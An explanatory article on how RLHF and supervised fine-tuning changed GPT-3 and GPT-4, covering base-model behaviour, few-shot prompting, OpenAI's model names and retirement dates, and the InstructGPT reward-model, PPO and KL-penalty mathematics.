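# GPT-3 without RLHF and GPT-4: what reinforcement learning from human feedback changes in a language model

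## Text predictors and assistants

OpenAI, an American AI company, published the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and its successor GPT-4 in 2023. Both are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. The 2020 version of GPT-3 continued whatever a user typed. Given the first half of an article, it would write a second half. GPT-4, in the form most people know, answers questions and carries out requests. Part of this change comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of training in which people's judgments of a model's responses steer what it produces. But GPT-4 also started from a different network, and OpenAI trained some versions of GPT-3 with human feedback too.

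### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are chunks of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words or single characters. Barolo's guide for researchers, *From Tokens to Agents* (2026), puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Until recently, models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because the word reaches the network as one or a few tokens, not as ten letters.

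Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the candidate for the next place. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network until these probabilities fit real text. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it lowers the quantity

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which adds up, over every position t, how improbable the network made the token that really came next. A probability of 0.08 for the true token costs about 2.5 (in natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.8 costs about 0.2. The text supplies the right answer at each position, so nobody has to label anything, and training can run on as much text as a laboratory can collect.

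*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a network with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, that was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a more selective collection of web pages, 16% from books and 3% from English Wikipedia. Pretraining now commonly uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). A base model is one that has been pretrained but not trained on instructions or preferences.

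Turning probabilities into text takes one more step. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, over and over, until a stop marker comes up or the output reaches a set length. Always picking the likeliest token gives repetitive prose. Drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities gives variety, but the vocabulary holds so many unlikely tokens that a bad one turns up fairly often and derails the text. The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, T, which reshapes the probabilities before the draw:

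pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Barolo imagines a model that, after the words "The study found that", gives "participants" an 8% chance of coming next and "students" 3%. At a temperature (T) of 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second. The ratio rises to about 7 at T = 0.5 and falls to about 1.6 at T = 2. Output is predictable at low temperatures and becomes more varied and less coherent as the temperature rises. At all three settings the model samples its words at random, so the same prompt can give a different text on the next run.

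### One request, two models

The quantity L has no term for what a user wants. A base model treats a request as the beginning of a document and computes what would probably come next. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) illustrates the result with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well follow it with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since quiz questions on the web tend to appear next to other quiz questions. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI at the time, described GPT-3 similarly in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

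Verma's quiz is invented, but there are recorded cases. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on human demonstrations and preferences. Their 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shows outputs from both models on the same prompts. The models have the same architecture and 175 billion parameters each, and differ in the further training.

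One prompt came from a labeler, a contractor OpenAI paid to write prompts and judge outputs. The prompt defined "serendipity" as the happy occurrence of events by chance and ended with the instruction "Use the word in a sentence." The labeler's answer was a single sentence about running into Margaret and meeting Tom. GPT-3 continued with a new definition, "the ability to see something good in something bad", and then repeated the instruction. It did this twice more, with further definitions, each one wrong, and never used the word in a sentence. InstructGPT restated the definition and then gave a sentence about a woman named Lori who stumbles on the right job in a new city.

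GPT-3's output is quite reasonable by the standard of pretraining. A definition followed by an exercise looks like an item on a vocabulary worksheet, which is usually followed by another item. Other samples fit the same reading. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments, also in French. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it closed a quotation mark and listed four other questions, including how to get away with murder. When asked to make a shopping list from a recipe that broke off before the baking step, it wrote that step, which was to bake uncovered at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes.

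InstructGPT did write the list on that last prompt, but it wrote the baking instruction first and gave amounts of beef and mushrooms that the recipe never mentions. Its tendency to continue the document was weaker but still present.

A base model will also answer directly when an answer is the likely continuation of the document. Another labeler pasted in a news report on the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and added three numbered questions below it. GPT-3 returned three numbered answers. The first was wrong because it named Chief Justice Roberts, while in the report the Supreme Court announced the death. The second reproduced Ginsburg's last statement word for word. A passage followed by numbered questions is a reading exercise, and answers often come after the questions.

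Whether GPT-3 answers a question also depends on chance. For a given prompt there is some probability that it will answer, and for bare requests that probability is often low. When Ouyang and colleagues asked what a certain list does in a piece of computer code, the GPT-3 sample they printed was a set of four multiple-choice options, but they add that GPT-3 answers that question about half the time.

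These samples illustrate a mechanism and are not a measurement. OpenAI picked the French, theft and code prompts to make a point, and chose five of the fifteen labeler prompts to show a range of tasks. It did not select among the outputs. GPT-3 received only the request, with no preceding text to suggest that an answer should follow. OpenAI sampled GPT-3 at a temperature of 0.7 and InstructGPT at 1, because GPT-3 does poorly at high temperatures. Ouyang and colleagues think this put InstructGPT at a slight disadvantage.

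The visible difference can be small, as it is in a newer pair of models. Lambert prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same network, with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush, but the base model continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, while Tülu 3 answers in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms, and stops. Lambert also notes that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the mix of data in the later part of pretraining, so the contrast in 2022 was probably sharper than it would be with a base model today.

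### Showing the model what is wanted

A base model continues documents, so a user can get an answer by writing a document in which the answer comes next. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how users could coax GPT-3 into performing tasks with carefully engineered prompts. Users seem to have learned this quickly. Customers did not often send plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues had to ask labelers to write some to start their training.

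The most general way to get a text predictor to perform a task is few-shot prompting. The user puts several worked examples of the task before the new case, so that the most likely continuation is another answer in the same form. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with an instruction or a bare question and no examples (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the context window, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). The network's weights were the same in all three settings, which differed only in the text before the question.

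The LAMBADA test illustrates what the examples do. The task is to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that it should end after one word, so a language model spreads probability over longer continuations that are also good English. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank items and put several solved items first, each followed by its missing word. The model could then use the solved items to limit its answer to one word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on LAMBADA and on three tests of factual knowledge.

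| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |

Examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score much more on WebQuestions than on TriviaQA, where the zero-shot score was already high. GPT-3 had no access to outside documents, and the WebQuestions examples came from the test's training set, so they mostly could not have contained the answers to the test questions. The facts must already have been in the weights, so the zero-shot score of 14.4% understated what the network had stored. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions, or the style of answer the test expects, were unlike most of the text GPT-3 had seen.

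Examples do not always help. GPT-3 scored lower on LAMBADA with one example than with none, perhaps because a model needs several before the pattern is clear, and the same fill-in-the-blank format lowered the score of the smallest model in the study by almost 20 points. On some tests of inference and reading comprehension, GPT-3 did poorly even with examples. Brown and colleagues also leave open whether the network learns a task from the examples or only recognizes one it encountered in pretraining. Either way, a base model can often do a task that it does not do when simply asked.

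Researchers still test base models this way. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) puts three question-and-answer pairs before each test question because base models do not reliably follow bare instructions. *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can list facts, also gives base models examples, because a low score on a bare instruction could mean either that the model lacked the facts or that it missed the format. With examples, the base models in *ListQA* followed the format nearly as well as their instruction-tuned counterparts did without any, but the base models' answers still scored clearly lower in all three pairs of models.

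### Training after pretraining

Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes how a model responds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example responses, with the same next-token objective as pretraining. RLHF uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the model's responses get from a reward model, which is a second model fitted to human preferences.

SFT changes the training documents but keeps the objective. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains it as more next-token training on text in which answers follow questions, with a label such as "User" before each question and "Model" before each answer. After enough of this training, an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a question. The weights now encode the pattern that a user previously had to set up with a few-shot prompt.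 RLHF changes the objective. The network still produces one token at a time, but training now favors responses that score well, whether or not they resemble text that people write.

An instruction-tuned model has been trained by any such method to carry out requests, with or without RLHF. InstructGPT, as Ouyang and colleagues define it, had both SFT and RLHF. The serendipity example therefore cannot show which of them taught the model to write the sentence, and SFT alone might have been enough.

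Anyone who compares GPT-3 with GPT-4 has to distinguish what the added training changed from what the network could already do after pretraining. They also have to identify which model each claim is about, which is easy to get wrong. In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service through which developers send prompts to its models. After that, a person who reported that "GPT-3" had done something might have been using the base model or an instruction-tuned one.

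## Which models the names GPT-3 and GPT-4 cover

Developers using OpenAI's API have to specify a model by name, such as davinci or text-davinci-002. People called most of these models "GPT-3". The API names are much more precise, but they contain little information about how OpenAI trained each model. OpenAI explained the training on its "Model index for researchers" web page, which it published in late 2022 and has since withdrawn.

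Several papers used the index while it was online. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it to describe the six models they compared in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entries for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) cites the index and gives the order in which OpenAI built some models on others. These accounts agree where they overlap. The table combines them with what OpenAI has published about its other models.

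| Model | Date | Starting model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020, still on offer in 2022 | none | Pretraining only |
| davinci-instruct-beta | before 2022 | davinci | SFT on human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | by January 2022 | davinci | FeedME (a form of SFT) |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | a descendant of GPT-3, details unpublished | Next-token training on text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
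| text-davinci-003 | late 2022 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF, with the PPO algorithm |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | text-davinci-003 | Tuning for chat, including RLHF |
| davinci-002 | 2023 | unpublished | No instruction training |
| GPT-4 base | by March 2023, never on general sale | none | Pretraining only |
| gpt-4-0314 | March 2023 | GPT-4 base | RLHF, details withheld |
| gpt-4-0613 | June 2023 | presumably GPT-4 base | Presumably RLHF, details withheld |

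The four original GPT-3 base models on the API were ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Davinci, the largest, corresponds to the network that Brown and colleagues described.

The numbers at the ends of the names are misleading, because text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 started from different networks. OpenAI built the first on davinci and the second on code-davinci-002, a newer model whose training data included billions of lines of public source code. Davinci-002, without the "text-" prefix, is a separate model that OpenAI released in 2023 to replace davinci and curie.

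Some entries in the table are less certain than others. Ye and colleagues draw the link between GPT-3 and code-davinci-002 as a dashed line because OpenAI never explained how their training differed. They call text-davinci-003 an improved version of text-davinci-002, which doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning began from the finished text-davinci-002 or from an earlier stage of it. They report only that OpenAI started from text-davinci-003 to make gpt-3.5-turbo and optimized it for chat, possibly with a smaller network. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that gpt-3.5-turbo had RLHF. OpenAI also warned in the index that two models with the same training method might have had different training data.

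### FeedME

OpenAI called its method for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 FeedME, which according to Ye and colleagues stands for "Feedback Made Easy". It is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model responses that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

OpenAI did not publish a formula. If D is the set of prompts x with their accepted responses y, SFT normally lowers the quantity

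L(D) = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token of every response in D. Human ratings decide which responses enter D and have no other role in the formula. A response with a score of 6 therefore has the same effect on training as a response with a score of 1, namely none.

RLHF makes more use of human judgments than FeedME does. Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model to labelers' choices between responses, so the rejected responses also affected training. During reinforcement learning, the model then writes new responses, and the algorithm adjusts the model according to the scores the reward model gives them. With FeedME, the responses are fixed before training starts, and the model only learns to imitate them.

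The two methods may still be more similar than this suggests, because some of the model-written responses may have come from models trained with RLHF. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, and the discussion below it, one commenter asked Jan Leike which models wrote the rated samples used in FeedME. He answered that it was "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few samples from base models, if any. If some of those earlier models were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 learned to imitate their output and may have picked up some of their habits. OpenAI did not specify how it had trained them.

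OpenAI's product names made these differences hard to notice. The InstructGPT models that became the API's default in January 2022 were not the ones in the paper by Ouyang and colleagues. A side note in OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the LessWrong post, describes the deployed models as updated versions that used the same human feedback data and a "similar but slightly different training method", which was FeedME. So for most of 2022, customers who chose an InstructGPT model because they had read about RLHF in the paper were using a model trained without it. The first model in the table trained with RLHF in the strict sense is text-davinci-003. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its public list of retired models, groups text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 under "InstructGPT models" without mentioning the difference in method.

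### Three readings of "GPT-3 without RLHF"

Suppose someone recalls using "GPT-3 from 2022, without RLHF". The description fits davinci, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, and these behave quite differently.

The most literal reading of "GPT-3 without RLHF" is davinci, the 2020 model. Developers could still call it throughout 2022, and its training had not changed. Ouyang and colleagues printed outputs of this kind for GPT-3, such as the vocabulary worksheet.

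Code-davinci-002 fits because it is a 2022 model with no documented training on instructions or preferences. Researchers have called it GPT-3. *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data* (2024) describes it as "a powerful GPT-3 variant" with 175 billion parameters and says that OpenAI had fine-tuned it for code. Ye and colleagues call it the base of the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI lists it with davinci under "Base GPT models". OpenAI seems to have first used "GPT-3.5" publicly in the model index, so for most of 2022 GPT-3 was the only name users had for these models. Whether the training on code was part of pretraining or a later stage makes little difference here, because in either case the model learned to continue existing text and code.

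Text-davinci-002 counts as GPT-3 without RLHF only if "RLHF" strictly means reinforcement learning against a reward model. Some people use the term for any training on human ratings, which would include text-davinci-002, since people wrote some of its training responses and judged the rest. The model carries out plain requests, so anyone who remembers a GPT-3 that followed instructions in the summer of 2022 was probably using it. If the model drifted into more questions instead, it was probably a base model.

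Ye and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much these models differ. In one of their tests, the model saw three worked examples and then judged whether a laptop review was positive or negative about a particular feature. Code-davinci-002 was right 97.0% of the time, text-davinci-002 85.4%, and text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, 85.9%. Text-davinci-002 therefore scored much closer to the RLHF model than to code-davinci-002, the base model it came from. The comparison is slightly uneven, because they tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 questions and the other two on the full set of 331, and a different task can give a different order. But a model without RLHF is clearly not always a base model, since FeedME alone can change a model a lot after pretraining.

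The table also shows which comparisons are informative. Davinci and text-davinci-001 share a starting network, so a difference between them comes from FeedME. The same holds for code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. Davinci and text-davinci-002 differ in both the underlying network and the tuning, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. The closest available pair for isolating reinforcement learning is text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, though OpenAI may have changed the data as well.

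### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

GPT-4 has fewer names to sort out than GPT-3, but OpenAI has published much less about what they refer to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 is a Transformer, the same type of neural network as the earlier GPT models, and accepts images as well as text. OpenAI pretrained it on publicly available data, such as internet text, and on data licensed from other parties, then fine-tuned it with RLHF. OpenAI withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing used for training, how it built the dataset, and the training method beyond this outline. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models.

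According to the description of the tests, OpenAI mixed part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, into GPT-4's pretraining data. Parts of another test, BIG-bench, got in by accident, and OpenAI dropped that test from its results.

OpenAI also reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, the average of the quantity L from pretraining, shortly after training began. It measured the loss of smaller models on a body of its own program code and fitted the curve

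L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the computing used in training and a, b and c are constants. None of the smaller models used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the curve still predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. On the published chart, though, OpenAI set GPT-4's computing to 1 and expressed everything else as a fraction of it. Readers can check the prediction and still not learn how much computing GPT-4 took.

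"GPT-4" refers to two different models even within the technical report. OpenAI gave the RLHF model the professional and school exams, including the simulated bar exam on which it scored in the top 10% of test takers. It ran the standard research benchmarks on the base model, which customers could not use. The often-quoted 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is therefore the base model's score with five worked examples in the prompt.

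Few outsiders could use GPT-4's base model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered it to researchers on Twitter after the release, but *Impressions from base-GPT-4*, a discussion on LessWrong, says access was "given very selectively for research purposes". The longest reply is by a user called janus, who had access but was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share any outputs. Janus wrote with the model by having it produce four continuations of about 100 tokens each, choosing one and continuing from there. Janus found it far more capable than code-davinci-002 on technical subjects and also more sensitive to flaws in the prompt. These are one enthusiast's impressions, and nobody else could check them without the outputs.

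The name gpt-4 is an alias that OpenAI can point at different snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of the model. The digits in gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613 stand for 14 March and 13 June 2023. OpenAI's list of retired models gives gpt-4 as another name for gpt-4-0613, but that snapshot did not exist yet in the spring of 2023, so requests for gpt-4 must have gone to an earlier version then. The technical report came out in March 2023, so it cannot describe what OpenAI changed in the June snapshot.

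The interface a developer uses to reach a model doesn't show how the model was trained either. OpenAI offers a completions interface, which takes text and returns a continuation, and a chat interface, which takes a conversation. Base models run on the completions interface, but text-davinci-003 ran there too, and OpenAI lists "gpt-4-completions" as another alias of gpt-4-0613. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* used gpt-3.5-turbo in completion mode and rightly notes that this did not make it a base model.

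### What can still be run

In July 2023 OpenAI announced, in a post titled *GPT-4 API general availability*, that it would retire its older completion models. By then the chat interface accounted for 97% of its GPT API usage, and OpenAI did not plan to release more models for the completions interface. The dates below are for OpenAI's own API.

| Model | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| davinci, davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 | 4 January 2024 |
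| code-davinci-002 | 23 March 2023 or 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| davinci-002 | scheduled for 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4-0613 | scheduled for 23 October 2026 |

Code-davinci-002 has two dates because OpenAI lists it twice, once with its other code models and once with the base models, without explaining why the dates differ. Some of these models remained available for longer through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers who had set up text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 or code-davinci-002 before July 2023 could keep using them until 14 June 2024.

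OpenAI announced that from January 2024 it would automatically send requests for davinci to davinci-002, so an unchanged program would start to get its text from a different network. OpenAI's product page, *davinci-002*, gives the new model's knowledge cutoff as September 2021. The original davinci cannot have seen text from 2021, since the paper about it appeared in 2020. OpenAI also charged $2 per million tokens for davinci-002, a tenth of davinci's price, which may mean that the network is smaller. Results for davinci-002 are evidence about a GPT-3-style base model but do not reproduce results for davinci.

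OpenAI has probably shut down davinci-002 and gpt-4-0613 on schedule, but its list of shutdowns does not confirm this. By mid-November 2026 the list included only shutdowns from 1 December onward, and neither model was on it. The list leaves out past shutdowns, and its earlier entries are not fully reliable. In August 2026 it showed one GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-1106-preview, both as shut down in March and as due for shutdown in October. OpenAI uses "shutdown" to mean that a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. It says developers can in some cases arrange dedicated capacity and keep using the model, so a shutdown does not necessarily mean that OpenAI deletes the weights.

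OpenAI replaced davinci with davinci-002, another base model, but the replacements it recommends for davinci-002, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini, are instruction-tuned. Researchers who want a base model must now turn to other developers, such as Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models. These are imperfect substitutes for a GPT-3 from before 2022. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* uses davinci-002 as its main base model because the training data of newer ones, including Llama, may contain text written by other language models. A network pretrained on the output of assistants may answer a bare question like an assistant, even without being tuned to do so.

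## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The 2022 InstructGPT paper is OpenAI's fullest public account of RLHF. OpenAI withheld the corresponding details for GPT-4, so the paper is also the best guide to how it trained later models, although the procedure may have changed a good deal since then.

Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 with supervised learning, then trained the reward model, and finally used reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of training prompts for each step.

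| Step | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The customers were trying out earlier instruction-tuned models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing its models. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each user and removed near-duplicates. About 40 labelers did the writing and ranking.

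### Demonstrations and rankings

For supervised fine-tuning, labelers wrote the response they thought the user wanted. Many of the 12,725 prompts were similar, because labelers often wrote one instruction with several solved examples, and OpenAI made several prompts from it by drawing different sets of those examples. The responses were short, averaging 38 tokens for labelers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

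To create training data for the reward model, labelers read a prompt with several responses, rated each response from 1 to 7, and then ranked them. Most responses came from models with only supervised fine-tuning, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when judging training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one OpenAI later used to grade InstructGPT.

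The reward model is itself a GPT-3-type network, with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI removed the last layer, which computes token probabilities, and put in one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. For each prompt, training lowers the quantity

loss = − [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

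where the sum runs over the pairs, y_w is the response the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. OpenAI left out ties.

The difference between two scores thus determines the predicted probability that the labeler prefers one response to the other. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

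Each response appears in several pairs. When OpenAI first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. OpenAI solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update, which also reduced computation because the network had to process each response only once.

In a test with five groups of labelers, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labelers whose other rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% for labelers in the group left out of training. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A reward model is therefore about as good at predicting a labeler's preferences as another labeler is, but the preferences are noisy.

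OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for language models of every size, including the one with 175 billion parameters. A larger reward model might have predicted preferences better, but its training was less stable, and using it in the next step would have taken much more computation.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In this step, the language model writes a response to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights. Each exchange ends after one response. OpenAI ran this on about 256,000 responses in 500 batches of 512, using each prompt about eight times.

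PPO compares each response's score with an estimate from another network, the value function, because an average response to an easy prompt may score higher than an excellent response to a hard one. If the score is higher than the estimate, PPO raises the probability of the response's tokens, and if it is lower, PPO reduces their probability. OpenAI started the value function from a copy of the reward model. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved by about 20% in the favored direction since the model wrote the response, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

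The full quantity that training raises is

J = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

where E stands for an average, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from, and z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data.

The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score. It is the only part of the formula that contains information about what labelers like.

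The term with β is the KL penalty, which compares how likely the response is under the two models. The average of the logarithm in this term over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. OpenAI set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty weak. If the model has become 100 times as likely to write a certain response, the logarithm is 4.6 and the penalty is 0.09. Labelers would prefer a response with a score advantage of 0.09 only about 52% of the time. Labelers nevertheless gave poor ratings to models trained without the penalty (β = 0), as they did to models trained with β = 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

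The term with γ is the pretraining objective with its sign reversed, because training maximizes J. While PPO changed how the model responds to prompts, this term kept it good at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning alone had lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength did not restore the scores, but the pretraining term largely did. Ouyang and colleagues call the variant with γ = 0 "PPO" and the variant with γ = 27.8 "PPO-ptx". Unless they specify otherwise, "InstructGPT" means PPO-ptx.

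OpenAI started reinforcement learning from a different fine-tuned model, π_SFT, than the one in the paper's comparisons. It trained π_SFT on the demonstrations for only two passes, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and trained the comparison model for 16. Comparing InstructGPT with the paper's SFT model therefore does not show exactly what PPO added to π_SFT.

### Imitating text and scoring responses

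Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the probabilities of tokens, and their basic update rules look alike. For a response y, supervised fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction

Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where ∇ means the direction in the space of weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. Reinforcement learning, in its simplest form, uses

A · Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

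where A is the score minus the expected score. In supervised fine-tuning a person wrote y, or at least approved it, and training always makes it more likely. In reinforcement learning the model has just written y, and when A is negative the same step makes y less likely.

On the serendipity prompt, supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the labeler's sentence, including the names Margaret and Tom, although other names would have worked as well. The training text doesn't indicate that repeating the instruction with a new definition, as GPT-3 did, is a mistake. Because probabilities add up to 1, raising the probability of the demonstration slightly lowers that of all other responses, good and bad. In reinforcement learning, the model might itself repeat the instruction with a new definition. The reward model would presumably give that response a low score, and PPO would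 make it less likely. A good sentence about someone other than Margaret would get a high score.

A score for a whole response doesn't identify which tokens were responsible for it, so training can penalize a good beginning because of a bad ending. These effects partly average out over many samples, and the value function helps by estimating the expected score at each point in the response.

Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the demonstrations, their SFT models were already getting worse at predicting the text of new demonstrations. But with further passes, the models' responses kept getting higher scores from both the reward model and labelers. Evidently, a model can produce better responses while becoming worse at predicting exactly what a labeler would have written.

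Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one exact movie quotation. A model that practically never produced it by chance learned nothing.

### What the KL penalty does to the probabilities

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution. Write π_ref for the model that the penalty refers to, which for InstructGPT is π_SFT. The distribution that gives the highest possible value is

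π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model thus takes the old probability of each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

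r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

If we put this in place of r in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*)

The first part does not depend on the model being trained. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and only three answers are possible. The reference model gives an evasive answer with probability 0.70, a terse one with probability 0.25 and a clear one with probability 0.05. The reward model scores them −1, 0 and 2. At β = 1, the formula multiplies 0.70 by e⁻¹, 0.25 by 1 and 0.05 by e², which gives 0.258, 0.250 and 0.369. Dividing each by their total, 0.877, gives new probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The table shows the result for other values of β.

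| | Evasive | Terse | Clear | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.60 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.54 | 0.003 |
| β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 1.74 | 2.37 |
| β close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 |

At β = 1, the evasive answer is still as likely as the terse one despite its lower reward, because it was much more likely before training. At β = 0.5, the rewards count twice as much in the exponent, and the model gives the clear answer almost every time. With no penalty, it would always give the clear answer.

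Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training then means finding the network closest to this posterior. In this interpretation, a large β, which is a strong penalty, makes the evidence weak, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty gives only a modest update.

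Korbak and colleagues argue that the objective needs the penalty. If the only goal were to maximize expected reward, the ideal language model would produce only the single best response to each prompt, even with better exploration or a more accurate reward model. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, they argue, nobody would want a model that can write only one text. They conclude that the benefit comes from keeping the model close to a target distribution, and that reinforcement learning is just one way to do this. As support, they cite generative distributional control, which also brings a model close to a target distribution and gets comparable results with an objective that does not reduce to maximizing a reward.

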